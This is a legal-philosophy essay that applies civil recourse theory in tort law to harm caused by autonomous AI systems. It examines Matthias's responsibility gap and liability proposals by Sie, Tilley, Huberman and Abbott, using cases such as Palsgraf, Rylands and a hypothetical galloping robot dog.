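# Civil recourse theory and responsibility gaps from autonomous AI

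## What civil recourse theory requires of a tort claim

Civil recourse theory is an account of what tort law is for. A tort is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which the injured person can sue. Benjamin Zipursky, an American law professor, introduced the theory in 1998 and has since developed it with his colleague John Goldberg. Their book *Recognizing Wrongs* (2020) is its fullest statement. They hold that tort law gives victims of legally recognised wrongs the power to seek redress from those who wronged them. They admit that this sounds close to a truism, but it sounds less like one when an AI system that no human directly controlled injures somebody, because the victim may have no wrongdoer to sue. This difficulty underlies what the philosopher Andreas Matthias called the responsibility gap.

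Negligence is liability for injuring someone by failing to take the care a reasonable person would take, as when a driver looks at his phone and hits a cyclist. Strict liability does not require proof of carelessness. A demolition firm whose blasting cracks a neighbour's wall generally has to pay for the damage, however careful it was. Products liability is the liability of makers and sellers for injuries that defective products cause. Vicarious liability is one party's liability for a wrong that another party committed. If the driver was delivering parcels for an employer, the cyclist can usually sue the employer as well, even if the employer was not careless.

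### The four features of a tort

Goldberg and Zipursky find four features in every tort, which Oberdiek (2020) lists in a review of *Recognizing Wrongs*. First, an authoritative legal source, such as a statute or a line of court decisions, must recognise the conduct as a wrong. Goldberg and Zipursky follow the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart in holding that a person has a legal duty not to do something if a valid legal rule forbids it, whether or not the rule is morally sound.

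The wrong must also include an injury. A driver who races through a village at night and hits nobody may deserve a fine, and Goldberg and Zipursky accept that she may have breached a moral duty not to put others at unreasonable risk. But she has committed no tort, because the duty in tort is not to injure. The wrong must also be relational, so it must breach a duty owed to a particular person or class of persons and not merely be antisocial. Finally, the victim must be able to act on the wrong. Whoever commits a tort becomes answerable to the person injured, who decides whether to sue.

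The relational feature matters most, and the standard illustration is *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad*, which New York's highest court decided in 1928. Helen Palsgraf was waiting on a station platform when railroad guards helped a man with a package onto a moving train. The package, which held fireworks, fell and exploded, and a set of scales some distance away toppled onto her. She lost her case, even though the guards had arguably been careless and their carelessness had led to her injury. Judge Benjamin Cardozo reasoned that the guards might have wronged the man by endangering his package, but nothing about the package suggested a danger to a woman standing well down the platform. They had therefore breached no duty to her, and she could not sue for the breach of a duty to him. The dissenting judge, William Andrews, thought that everyone owes the world at large a duty not to create unreasonable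 danger. On that view, almost anyone hurt by careless conduct is a possible plaintiff, subject to limits on how far the law traces consequences.

Goldberg and Zipursky agree with Cardozo that only the person whose own right the defendant violated may sue. They call this rule the proper-plaintiff principle, and it is what "standing" means here. Their reason, on Oberdiek's account, is that the violation of the right gives the victim the power to litigate. That power leaves a defendant seriously exposed, so courts should grant it sparingly.

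### A power to sue, and no automatic duty to pay

The two authors describe what follows a wrong using terms from Wesley Hohfeld, an early twentieth-century American jurist who sorted legal relations into matching pairs. One person's right matches another person's duty. A power, the ability to change someone's legal position, matches that person's liability, or exposure to the change.

Before the accident, the cyclist has a right that the driver not carelessly injure her, and he has the corresponding duty. When he hits her, she acquires a power to summon him to court, and he acquires a liability to appear and answer. He does not yet have a legal duty to pay, and he never will if she doesn't sue. If she sues and wins, the court orders a remedy. Zipursky stressed in *Civil Recourse, Not Corrective Justice* (2003) that the state imposes liability only when a plaintiff demands it.

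Zipursky was writing against corrective justice theory, whose best-known defenders are Jules Coleman and Ernest Weinrib. They start from Aristotle's idea that a wrongful injury upsets a balance between two people. On their view, the injurer therefore owes the victim a duty of repair, and a court that awards damages makes him perform it. Zipursky raised three objections. First, courts grant many remedies that have nothing to do with making the victim whole; the book's examples include punitive damages and injunctions. Second, courts turn away many plaintiffs whom a defendant has tortiously and foreseeably injured, even though he would owe them repair under the corrective account. Third, there is no unconditional legal duty to pay on a close reading of the law.

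Dougherty and Frick (2021), in *Morality and Institutional Detail in the Law of Torts*, are sympathetic to the theory but object that it leaves people's moral rights and duties out of its foundations. They add that its arguments do not explain why a legal duty of redress arises only at the end of a case, or why the victim has to bring the case. They would rather treat tort suits as a way of enforcing wrongdoers' moral duties of repair. Goldberg and Zipursky (2022), in *Replies to Commentators*, reject this proposal on both legal and moral grounds. The objection still has some force. A driver who wrecks a neighbour's bicycle and brings the money the next morning seems to be paying what he owes, not just avoiding a lawsuit. Civil recourse theorists can accept that he has a moral duty to pay while denying that the purpose of the courts is to enforce it.

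Their own explanation of why the state must supply the power draws on the social contract tradition of John Locke. Oberdiek describes it as an argument about what citizens can reasonably demand before they recognise a government's authority. Citizens would have no reason to accept a state that left them no way to vindicate their rights against those who wronged them, so the state has to define the wrongs and provide impartial officials to hear complaints.

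A larger camp treats tort law as a tool. William Prosser, the dominant American torts scholar of the mid-twentieth century, saw its purposes as compensating the injured and deterring bad conduct. Rustad (2013), in *Twenty-First Century Tort Theories*, contrasts civil recourse with the economic approaches of Guido Calabresi and Richard Posner. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, use this kind of reasoning to weigh the benefits of product liability against its costs, and conclude that the case for it is weak for a wide range of products.

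Goldberg and Zipursky reply that neither goal explains who gets to sue. Compensation does not explain why so much depends on whether the defendant did wrong, and deterrence does not explain why the victim can sue and almost nobody else can. A deterrence theorist has no obvious reason to care that the Long Island guards were careless towards the man with the package and not towards Mrs Palsgraf. Goldberg and Zipursky accept that tort suits compensate and deter. But *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law* (Goldberg and Zipursky 2010), their answer to Polinsky and Shavell, points out that a regulator can fine a manufacturer, and customers can stop buying from it, without the manufacturer ever having to answer to the person it hurt. By the same logic, a public fund that paid every victim in full would still not make wrongdoers answer to the people they hurt.

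### Strict standards and the trouble with *Rylands*

Strict liability looks like a problem for a theory that rests on wrongs. Goldberg and Zipursky's main defence is that most of what lawyers call strict liability is a demanding standard whose breach is still a wrong. Negligence, too, is judged by what a reasonable person would have done, so a clumsy or slow-witted driver who tries as hard as he can and falls short has still breached his duty. *The Strict Liability in Fault and the Fault in Strict Liability* (Goldberg and Zipursky, 2016) extends the point to battery, libel and nuisance, all of which courts define by objective and quite unforgiving standards.

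Goldberg and Zipursky admit one real exception, liability for abnormally dangerous activities. Oberdiek reports that they concede such cases probably do not fit their framework. This liability comes from *Rylands v. Fletcher*, an English case of the 1860s whose facts Open Casebook's *Strict Liability and Product Liability* recounts. Engineers dug a reservoir on the defendants' land, above a long-abandoned mine. When the reservoir was partly full, an old shaft gave way and water ran through connecting passages into the plaintiff's mine. The first court refused him damages, but the Exchequer Chamber reversed in 1866, and under Justice Blackburn's rule the plaintiff did not have to prove negligence or fault. Landowners may build a reservoir, and do so carefully, but they must still pay if the water escapes. They have violated no standard of conduct, so the plaintiff has recourse without having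 been wronged.

Goldberg and Zipursky call the category they concede marginal. Calnan (2012) argues in *The Distorted Reality of Civil Recourse Theory* that they badly underestimate how pervasive strict liability is. Part of the dispute is about how to classify torts. Lawyers ordinarily treat negligence as fault-based and, as Goudkamp notes, class defamation with *Rylands* as strict liability. Goldberg and Zipursky instead group libel with negligence, as a wrong that is easy to commit innocently. Readers who reject this grouping are left with a large exception rather than a small one.

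Geistfeld, in *Tort Law and Civil Recourse*, also objects to the book's definition of a tort as a kind of mistreatment, even where the defendant's conduct was blameless. He thinks the definition fit the early common law, when people without a central government to protect them had to defend their honour and any injury counted as an affront. He finds it anachronistic for modern accidents, since the law now aims mainly to prevent injuries and compensate for them. He seems right that "mistreatment" is the wrong word, since few people would say that a learner driver doing her best had mistreated the pedestrian she hit. The structure of the theory can probably survive without the word, provided that a tort still requires the breach of a duty to the victim.

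### Why selling a defective product is a wrong

Goldberg and Zipursky argue that the label "strict" is misleading for products liability. As under *Rylands*, the injured person need not prove carelessness, but the seller is liable only if the product that caused the injury was defective, meaning substandard in some way. Courts recognise three kinds of defect, and each in some sense connotes fault. A product with a manufacturing defect is a flawed unit that the maker let reach the market, one with a design defect had a worse design than it should have had, and one with a warning defect was sold without the warnings that would have made it reasonably safe.

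On their account, the wrong is injuring someone by sending a dangerously defective product into the stream of commerce. They derive the duty from two older ones. Like a seller's implied warranty, it concerns the condition of the goods, but it also protects people who bought nothing from the defendant. Like negligence, it is a duty not to injure, but the plaintiff need not show a lack of ordinary care in design or manufacture. In one of their examples, a child bites into a nail in a sandwich made with canned tuna her grandfather bought. Even if the cannery was well run, the manufacturer is liable to her as long as nothing suggests that the nail got in after the can left the manufacturer. In another example, much closer to ordinary blame, a drug company knows of studies suggesting a fourfold rise in heart attacks and tells its sales force to play them down.

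Goldberg and Zipursky's defence covers only injuries caused by a defective product. For injuries without "even a whiff of manufacturer fault", they say they understand the suspicion that consumers would rather pay less for products and buy their own insurance. Gregory Keating, another tort theorist, would go further. As Steel describes Keating's position, products liability and vicarious liability both rest on conditional duties to compensate, which follow from fairness in matching burdens to benefits. A firm that profits from a risky activity may carry it on, so long as it pays for the injuries. On this view, a victim can have a claim even if the product was not defective.

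### Where the list of wrongs comes from

All this assumes a settled list of wrongs, which civil recourse theory takes from convention. On this view, tort law grew out of moral judgments that most people in a community accept and that courts have elaborated over time. Oberdiek objects that this explains the list without justifying it. The theory offers a Lockean argument for the state's duty to provide recourse, but its only support for the duties whose breach triggers recourse is their origin in convention, and a rule that people accept as binding may not in fact give them good reason to obey. Gerhart (2021) similarly argues in *Concepts All the Way Down* that a concept of "wrong" cannot define its own content, so judges cannot find out whether some new conduct is wrongful by consulting the concept.

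According to the book, judges begin with uncontroversial wrongs rather than reasoning in the abstract. When litigants press them, they extend the list case by case, considering prevailing norms and what courts are competent to decide. This describes how courts come to recognize new claims, but it does not really meet Oberdiek's demand for a justification.

The history of defective products illustrates this method, since each step started from a wrong that courts already recognised. In *Winterbottom v. Wright* (1842) an English court allowed only direct buyers to sue sellers for negligence. In *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916) New York's highest court let a person injured by a carelessly made car sue the manufacturer although he had bought it from someone else. In *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963) California's Supreme Court dropped the need to prove carelessness. The example does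 not fit the theory perfectly, because the judges behind the last step were thinking about deterrence and compensation at least as much as about wrongs, and Goldberg and Zipursky themselves say that those courts relied on rationales "more instrumental than doctrinal".

Under this method, a claim for a new kind of injury can succeed, but the plaintiff needs to argue from a settled wrong that is similar enough. Courts have fewer such wrongs to extend where a community has not yet decided what people owe one another.

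Even when a wrong is established, the plaintiff must also be able to say who committed it. People whose mothers had taken the drug DES in pregnancy could prove that its makers were negligent, but not which maker had supplied the dose that injured them. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), California's Supreme Court let such plaintiffs recover from the makers in proportion to their market shares. With few exceptions, other states' high courts have refused to extend this approach to products such as asbestos, lead paint and tobacco.

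On Goldberg and Zipursky's account, then, a person whom an AI system has injured has a tort claim only if she can point to all of the following:

1. A wrong: an injury to her through the breach of a legal duty that courts already recognise or can reach by extending one they do.
2. A wrongdoer: an identifiable party who breached that duty, or for whose breach another party must answer.
3. A victim to whom the wrongdoer owed the duty, who must be the plaintiff herself.
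4. A power to sue: a legal route by which she can bring that party before a court to answer to her.

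## Matthias's responsibility gap and whether lost control removes the wrong

A victim who sues in tort has to name somebody who breached a duty to her. Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that when a machine learns as it works, there may be nobody she can fairly name.

Matthias begins with ordinary machines. The operator is responsible for what a machine does if it works as its manufacturer specified, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't. Matthias attributes this to the operating manual, which describes how the machine will behave and so gives the operator control over it. Even a candle has an implicit manual. Someone who burns down his house with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its manufacturer is. Occasionally nobody is responsible. Suppose a technician on Earth is steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with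 radio signals taking twenty minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Society treats that as an accident and bears the loss.

Matthias thinks learning machines push more and more cases into this last group. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. It is just to hold someone responsible for an outcome only if she knew the relevant facts and had control over what happened.
2. A machine that learns in operation changes the rules it acts on, in response to surroundings its makers never saw.
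3. So neither the programmer, the manufacturer nor the operator can predict or control what it will do in a particular situation.
4. So it is unjust to hold any of them responsible for what it does then.

Most of Matthias's technical discussion supports the third step. A programmer who writes code line by line can inspect and correct every instruction. A neural network stores what it has learned as numerical weights, which nobody can read as a list of rules, so its makers have to infer what it has learned by testing it. In reinforcement learning, where a system improves by trial and error, learning may continue after installation. A controller for sixteen elevators in a ninety-floor tower can adapt to a week-long conference on one floor only by trying things, some of which will turn out badly. Matthias concludes that such errors are a precondition of learning and not just a product flaw.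 A human supervisor can't always step in either, because the machine may have better information or act too fast. He thinks giving up these machines is unrealistic, so society is left with the responsibility gap.

### The robot that learned to gallop

Matthias's most useful example for tort law is a robot pet. Sony had been selling a robot dog, AIBO, since 1999, and researchers had shown that it could learn new ways of walking when its built-in gait did not suit a deep carpet. Matthias imagines an advanced version that keeps adjusting its walk to improve its performance. It learns that galloping reduces friction with the floor and makes the battery last longer. While running around the apartment, it collides with a small child and injures him. Nobody programmed the gallop, and the parents did not ask for it. Matthias asks whether the manufacturer is responsible, or the parents for switching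 the robot on, or nobody. He does not answer, but his argument suggests that nobody is responsible.

In another of Matthias's cases, an elevator that has been adapting to a building's traffic leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. In a third, a system for diagnosing lung cancer in places without a senior pathologist rarely misses a cancer but raises more false alarms as a result, and it wrongly identifies a patient as ill. Matthias says the programmer did the best he could.

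The cancer case fits the argument badly because the programmer knowingly chose which kind of error the system would tend to make. His excuse, if he has one, is that the choice was reasonable, not that he lost control.

### What a defendant has to foresee

Matthias says he will mostly treat moral and legal responsibility together, which causes much of the trouble when his argument is applied to tort law. By control, he means control over a particular act, such as a single gallop across a room. But negligence depends on whether a reasonable person would have foreseen the kind of harm that happened and taken precautions against it.

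Huberman (2020), in *Tort Law, Corrective Justice and the Problem of Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm*, cites cases in which defendants were liable because the kind of harm was foreseeable, even though the way it happened was not. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workers left a manhole open and unattended with warning lamps beside it. Children dropped the lamps in, causing an explosion that burned them. Nobody could have foreseen the explosion, but the House of Lords held that it was enough that burns were foreseeable. A Manitoba court applied the same reasoning in 1971 to a man who had improvised a dangerous way of starting a motor toboggan. The toboggan got away from his son and broke a gas pipe at a school, which caught fire. The court held the man liable because physical damage to the building was foreseeable, even if a gas explosion was not.

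Courts do not always describe the risk so generously. In *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing* (1964), a cement cover fell into a cauldron of molten liquid, and an explosion below the surface burned an employee. The English Court of Appeal defined the foreseeable risk as burns from splashing, so he lost. In 2018, Canada's Supreme Court ruled for a garage that had left cars unlocked. A teenager had stolen one and crashed it, severely injuring his friend, but the court found too little evidence that the garage should have expected minors to steal its cars.

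The child's case therefore depends on how a court describes the risk. He probably loses if the court asks whether Sony should have foreseen that a robot would start galloping to save its battery, but he has a good argument if it asks whether Sony should have foreseen that a robot moving freely around a home might run into a child. The second description seems better because Sony could take precautions without predicting the gallop. It could cap the robot's speed, or make it stop when something small is in front of it, and still let it learn within those limits. Huberman cites a 2016 news report of a security robot that knocked down a toddler in a shopping mall, and each such incident makes it harder for the next manufacturer to argue that it could not have foreseen a collision.

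Matthias anticipates part of this reply in a footnote. He grants that people can predict a learning machine's behaviour statistically, for example that 97 per cent of elevators will run within 1 per cent of their best performance. But he says that such a figure does not help with responsibility because it is no guarantee against errors. Statistical predictions do help a great deal in establishing negligence. A driver who speeds past a school every morning cannot know on which day a child will step out, but the probability that one will is enough to make her careless.

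In another footnote, Matthias concedes that the elevator's manufacturer might be responsible for selling it without properly advertising its dangers, but calls this "a different point". In tort, this is nearly the main point, because the plaintiff sues over something a person or company did, such as designing the machine, selling it without a warning or switching it on near a toddler.

None of this closes the gap completely, because a risk can be foreseeable and still reasonable to run. Suppose Sony capped the robot's speed, padded it, tested it in homes with small children and printed a clear warning, and the parents were in the room. If the robot still knocks the child over, he has no claim in negligence. Huberman adds that even if somebody was careless, the plaintiff has to connect the injury to that carelessness, and a defendant can answer that the machine picked up the harmful behaviour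 from its surroundings. The remaining part of Matthias's gap is therefore mostly harm that happened although everyone took reasonable care, plus harm that carelessness may have caused but nobody can trace. Neither kind of harm is unique to learning machines, though they may produce more of both.

### How today's agents differ

The machines Matthias described kept learning while in use. Most AI agents in use in 2026 do so only in a limited sense. A developer trains a large language model, fixes its weights and releases it, and an agent built on that model usually uses the same weights for every task. Its input varies, including the user's instructions, the files and web pages it opens, and any notes saved from earlier work. The premise that the machine rewrites its own rules therefore describes these agents poorly. A developer can test the same model that later causes harm, and a deployer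 can keep a record of what the agent did. The maker of a robot dog whose gait had changed in somebody's living room would have neither advantage.

Matthias's worry about prediction has held up better. Researchers can still only partly interpret a model's weights, and an agent may take hundreds of steps before anyone checks them. The range of possible harms has also grown. A robot pet can do little more than bump into people, trip them or break things, but an agent that writes software, sends messages and spends money can injure people in ways that are harder to list in advance. A plaintiff injured by such an agent therefore needs the court to describe the foreseeable harm more broadly than the child in the robot pet case does.

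### Blame and the other kinds of responsibility

Moral philosophers have also objected that Matthias runs several things together. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, divide the problem into four:

- A culpability gap opens when nobody deserves blame, as after an avoidable car crash that no individual could have predicted or prevented.
- A moral accountability gap opens when people cannot explain their own decisions, like a doctor who cannot tell a patient why the software reached its diagnosis.
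- A public accountability gap is the same failure in government, for example when an agency relies on a private contractor's system that outsiders cannot examine.
- An active responsibility gap opens when engineers, managers or users do not recognise their duty to prevent harm, or are unable or unwilling to fulfil it.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that Matthias saw only the culpability gap, and they call him a fatalist for treating it as new and intractable. Bureaucracies and corporations produced such gaps long before machine learning. They propose "meaningful human control", which means designing the whole arrangement of people and machines to respond to the right human reasons, and ensuring that at least one person involved understands both the system's limits and her own responsibility for it. A manager who puts a car on the road knowing that nobody can adequately predict its behaviour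 may then be to blame for that decision.

The division is useful for tort law because liability requires less than blame does. Few people would call the clumsy driver culpable, but he has still committed a tort. A gap in culpability may therefore leave the victim's claim intact. A gap in accountability could hurt her more in practice, because she will struggle to prove a breach if nobody can explain what happened.

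*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a handbook chapter, replies to Matthias more directly. Its central example is a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and seriously injures a cyclist. He has no control during the seizure, yet many people would hold him responsible because he knew that one was possible and chose to drive. Similarly, someone who uses a self-driving car cannot predict what it will do next, but she knows the kinds of accident it might have. The chapter accepts that a gap may remain where the consequences really are unforeseeable.

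The example shows that losing control is not in itself an excuse. But it leads to the further claim that people who take a risk are responsible for whatever comes of it, which is too broad because every driver takes a risk. The epileptic driver seems responsible because driving in his condition was an unreasonable risk. If his doctor had cleared him after ten years without a seizure, the intuition that he is responsible would weaken considerably, so the argument again depends on reasonable care.

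The chapter also argues that a gap might not matter much, since a programmer can fix the fault so that it doesn't happen again, and there are other ways of honouring a victim, such as a funeral. Civil recourse theorists would find this hard to accept, because a funeral gives the family no power to hold anyone accountable.

### Sie: no breach, no tort

Three writers who take the structure of tort law seriously have proposed answers for victims who cannot recover in negligence. The most austere is Sie's, in *Medical AI, Civil Recourse Theory, and No-Fault Compensation* (2025). On his reading of civil recourse theory, no tort has occurred if an AI system contributes to a patient's injury and she cannot show that her physician or anyone else breached a duty to her. He rejects proposals to make companies in the supply chain strictly liable because he thinks such proposals turn tort law into a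 tool for deterrence and compensation.

Sie admits that this seems harsh, so he would pay patients from a no-fault fund modelled on the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program. Congress created that programme in 1986 and finances it with a tax on vaccines, and claimants do not have to prove fault. Holm, Stanton and Bartlett (2021), in *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care*, had already argued that AI systems which advise health professionals strengthen the case for such schemes. One of Sie's reasons is to protect innovation by keeping fear of liability from discouraging the people who build and use medical AI.

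Matthias's lung-cancer patient is the kind of person Sie has in mind. The child is worse off, because he has no tort claim if Sony and his parents took reasonable care and the robot was not defective, and a fund for medical injuries will not pay him. A legislature could set up a similar fund for domestic robots, perhaps with a small charge on each one sold, which would cover his treatment without anyone having to explain why the robot galloped.

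Sie can fairly reply to the complaint that a fund makes nobody answer to the victim by saying that where nobody did wrong, there is nothing to answer for. The more serious objection is that a fund would not separate these cases from those in which someone did wrong. Claimants who need not prove fault have little reason to look for it, and so do the fund's administrators. People injured by a covered vaccine generally have to go through the federal programme before they can sue the manufacturer. If a robot fund worked the same way, it would also take in the child whose robot galloped after Sony had seen the problem in testing and shipped it anyway, and he might never find out that he had been wronged. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci make a related criticism of what they call "legal solutionism", which is that deciding who pays does not settle who was responsible or how to prevent the next injury.

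Sie also treats the list of duties as more or less closed, but courts can extend it. The absence of a breach under current law therefore does not show that courts should refuse to recognize a tort in the future.

### Tilley: delegation as the wrong

Tilley (2022), in *Just Strict Liability*, proposes such an extension. She argues that tort law exists to make members of a community take care around one another, and that care depends on abilities people use without noticing. For example, a driver who sees children playing on the pavement knows that children run into roads, and slows down. Someone who hands a task over completely to a thing without these abilities gives up the chance to take care around the people it encounters. Tilley holds that giving up this chance wrongs anyone the thing injures, even if the decision was sensible and the thing is usually safe.

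The theory covers *Rylands*, which Goldberg and Zipursky leave outside their framework. The reservoir's owners used a mass of water that could neither detect nor avoid a neighbour's mine, and dynamite is equally incapable of avoiding harm. Tilley finds support in the rule against spring guns, which fire automatically at trespassers. The Restatement, an influential summary of American tort law, explains that an intruder may be there by mistake and deserves the chance of safety that comes from "the presence of a human being capable of judgment". Tilley also points out that early twentieth-century courts refused to class cars with dynamite, reasoning that a driver controls a car.

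Tilley's test for AI is whether the system replaces a person or assists one. In 2015 the Associated Press published an automated story reporting that Netflix's share price had fallen by 71 per cent since January. The price had actually doubled, but the software had misread a seven-to-one stock split. No editor saw the story before it was published, so Tilley would apply strict liability. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for shoplifting after facial recognition software wrongly matched him. Officers made the decision themselves, so she would ask whether they were negligent.

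Tilley's treatment of dogs suggests that strict liability may not cover the galloping robot, even though nobody was steering it. A guard dog does a job its owner would otherwise do or pay for, which helps to explain why the owner can be strictly liable for the injuries it causes. A companion dog replaces nobody's labour, and negligence generally applies. A robot pet is a companion, so the child would again have to prove negligence. If the parents had left the robot to mind him, it would have replaced a person's care, and they would be strictly liable. Tilley says that when a consumer puts a self-driving car to personal use, the consumer is strictly liable because the car replaces her driving. The parents' liability would be some help to a visiting child but not much to their own.

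Tilley's theory is weakest where the machine is safer than the person it replaces. If a car brakes sooner than any human driver could, a pedestrian would rather meet it than an average motorist, and it is strange to say that its owner wronged the pedestrian by choosing it. Tilley replies that people can fail in care either by caring badly or by opting out, and that using a safer car is still opting out. But choosing the safer car could equally be a way of taking care. The comparison with dynamite is also strained, because a robot, unlike an explosion, can change course when a child appears. Tilley's claim that AI cannot put people in context as humans do was easier to defend in 2022 than it is now.

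She accepts that, under the Restatement, strict liability of this kind applies only to uncommon activities, so it may lapse once most people own self-driving cars. She warns courts not to infer consent too quickly, since pedestrians cannot choose streets without such cars. Even so, the limit makes the problem worse, because a wrong that disappears once enough people commit it looks more like a rule for new technology than a wrong to the victim.

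### Huberman: answering for the machine's conduct

Huberman works within corrective justice rather than civil recourse theory, but he too needs a link between one defendant's wrong and one plaintiff's loss. He thinks ordinary doctrine treats harm from a learning machine much like harm from a natural event. He finds the result incongruous, because someone who does a job carelessly can be liable for the injury but may escape liability by sending a machine to do it. Unlike Tilley, Huberman doubts that using such machines should be classed with using explosives or keeping wild animals, since some of the machines should be safer than people.

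*A Theory of Vicarious Liability for Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm* (Huberman, 2021) proposes a solution borrowed from employment law. A court would ask whether the machine's outward behaviour met the standard of a reasonable person. If it did not, and the harm belonged to the characteristic risks of using the machine, whoever deployed it would be liable, even if they had not foreseen the act. Huberman relies on *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968), where a drunken coastguard sailor turned some wheels on a drydock wall for no apparent reason and the ship fell against the dock. The government had to pay because damage of that sort was a risk of running ships with sailors. Machines would be "pure legal agents", able to make their deployers liable without being legal persons.

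The child does better under this rule than under the other two. A person who charged through a room without looking out for a toddler would be careless, so the robot's gallop counts as a tort. Collisions are also a characteristic risk of letting a robot run about. Huberman allows that the deployer may be the user or the distributor, so the parents or the seller would pay, even if they had been careful.

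The difficulty is that an employer is liable when an employee breaches the employee's own duty, whereas a robot dog owes the child no duty. Huberman replies that the machine's conduct is only a proxy for the deployer's responsibility, so only people and companies have duties. But if the parents behaved as reasonable parents would, it is hard to say which of their duties the robot's galloping breached.

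## Treating the machine as the wrongdoer: Abbott's reasonable robot and legal personhood

Before Huberman, Ryan Abbott, a professor of law and health sciences, had argued for a similar test, in which courts judge a machine's conduct as if a person had acted. He proposed it in *The Reasonable Computer* (Abbott 2018) and restated the argument in *Reasonable Robots* (Abbott 2020), a chapter of his book *The Reasonable Robot*. While Huberman wants to help victims who would otherwise lose, Abbott wants fewer accidents, and he thinks tort law causes some by making safe machines costlier to use than less safe people.

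Suppose a taxi firm can choose between a human driver and a computer driver that would cost the same apart from liability. If the human injures someone, the victim has to prove negligence. If the computer does, Abbott says, its supplier is strictly liable for a defective product and will charge more to cover the risk. The firm then has a reason to choose the human even if the computer is safer.

Abbott uses simple arithmetic to show the harm this does. A human driver causes one death per 100 million miles and a computer driver causes one per billion. If each drives 10 billion miles, 110 people die, 100 of them because of the human. Making the computer ten times safer would lower the total only to 101, but replacing the human with a second copy of the computer would lower it to 20. Abbott concludes that the law should accept a weaker incentive to perfect the machines if more people will then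 use them.

### Three crane accidents

Abbott's rule covers systems that do a task a person could do and that determine for themselves how to do it. The supplier must first prove that its system is probably safer on average than a person. If the supplier succeeds, the court applies negligence instead of strict liability, and asks whether the machine's act was careless, not whether the supplier designed it well. Unlike Matthias, Abbott treats machines that learn and machines that follow fixed rules alike, because a person run over by either is hurt.

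He explains the rule with three accidents on a building site:

1. A crane operator mistakes the drop-off point and drops a steel frame on a passer-by. The operator was careless, so he is liable in negligence, and his employer may be too.
2. A crane tips over onto a passer-by while its operator is using it properly. The crane was defective, so its manufacturer and retailer are strictly liable.
3. A crane with no operator mistakes the drop-off point and drops a steel frame on a passer-by.

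Abbott says current law treats the third accident like the second, because both involve a defective product. He thinks it is more like the first, since the computer has taken over the operator's job and made the operator's mistake. He would therefore ask whether a reasonable operator would have dropped the frame there, and the supplier would have to pay the passer-by only if the answer is no.

Plaintiffs could challenge the supplier's safety figures. Abbott's figure for human drivers is one death per 100 million miles. If Tesla predicted that its cars would cause one death per 200 million miles but they actually caused one per 50 million, he would return the case to strict liability, because the cars would be twice as dangerous as human drivers rather than twice as safe. He considers letting a manufacturer rely on its honest belief that its cars are safe, but rejects the idea because it would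 give manufacturers less reason to monitor their cars.

### Do suppliers face strict liability now?

Abbott acknowledges that American products liability law mixes negligence, strict liability and contract, but he sets aside that complication, which matters a good deal here. The crane in the third accident probably runs the same software as every other crane of its model, so the passer-by can't easily argue that this particular crane was defective. She has to argue that the design itself was defective, which in many states means showing that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger. Courts decide this by weighing risks against costs, much as they do in negligence. Courts in other states ask what an ordinary consumer would expect, which may be easier for her to prove.

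Abbott's reform might therefore increase some suppliers' liability. Today the passer-by may need experts to examine the software and propose a better version. Under Abbott's test she would only have to show that a careful operator would have put the frame somewhere else. Abbott counts this simplicity as an advantage, and it does help her, but a rule that makes suppliers easier to sue would not encourage automation as he hopes. She would do worse if fog would have misled a careful human too but a cheap extra sensor would have prevented the accident. The missing sensor might well make the design defective, but she would lose under Abbott's rule because the crane did no worse than a reasonable person would have.

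It is also unsettled whether some AI systems are products at all. AI companies generally describe their chatbots as services, platforms or tools, according to *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard* (Giella, 2026). The bill would class chatbots as consumer products and make providers liable for injuries to users even if the providers took all reasonable care. It was still in committee in mid-November 2026. The bill would be largely unnecessary if chatbot companies clearly faced the strict liability that Abbott describes.

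### Are the machines safer?

Abbott's other premise, that computers were already safer drivers than people, has held up much better. He based this claim in 2018 partly on the fact that Tesla's Autopilot had driven about 130 million miles before its first known fatal crash. One death is very little evidence about a fatality rate, and Tesla expected the human in the car to stay alert.

The evidence is now far stronger. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group that American insurers fund, studied about 50 million miles driven by Waymo's driverless taxis. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that the taxis in the study had 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. Loupia's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026) reports Waymo's own figures, in which its cars had 841 fewer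 injury crashes over 271 million miles than human drivers would have had, with larger gaps for pedestrians and cyclists. Waymo puts the reduction at 82 per cent, which implies that about 185 injury crashes still happened, though other drivers may have caused many of them.

Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, doubts the insurers' comparison because crash data on driverless cars are harder to sort. Even so, Waymo could probably meet Abbott's burden of proof if a court counted injuries. It would be harder to meet with deaths, which Abbott uses in his own example. At his human rate of one death per 100 million miles, 271 million miles would produce about 2.7 deaths, and a fleet no safer than human drivers would have roughly a 7 per cent chance of causing none. A court would need a much longer record to distinguish that rate from one death per 200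 million miles.

### Holding people to the machine's standard

Once machines are safer than people and practical to use, Abbott would judge people by what a machine would have done. He imagines a driver going forty miles per hour on a dry road who hits a child who ran out 150 feet ahead. The same model of car under automated control would have stopped in about 100 feet, so the driver is liable, even if no reasonable human driver could have stopped in time. The standard would not apply if automation was unavailable or far too expensive, or if there was an overriding reason for a human to do the job. Eventually machines would have to meet the standard too, so a court might compare a self-driving Audi's stopping distance with those of self-driving Volvos.

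Abbott defends this by pointing out that negligence law already ignores personal limitations. In *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837), an English court held a man to the standard of ordinary prudence even though his lawyers argued he was not intelligent enough to meet it. Abbott thinks even good human drivers will one day be held to a standard they cannot meet.

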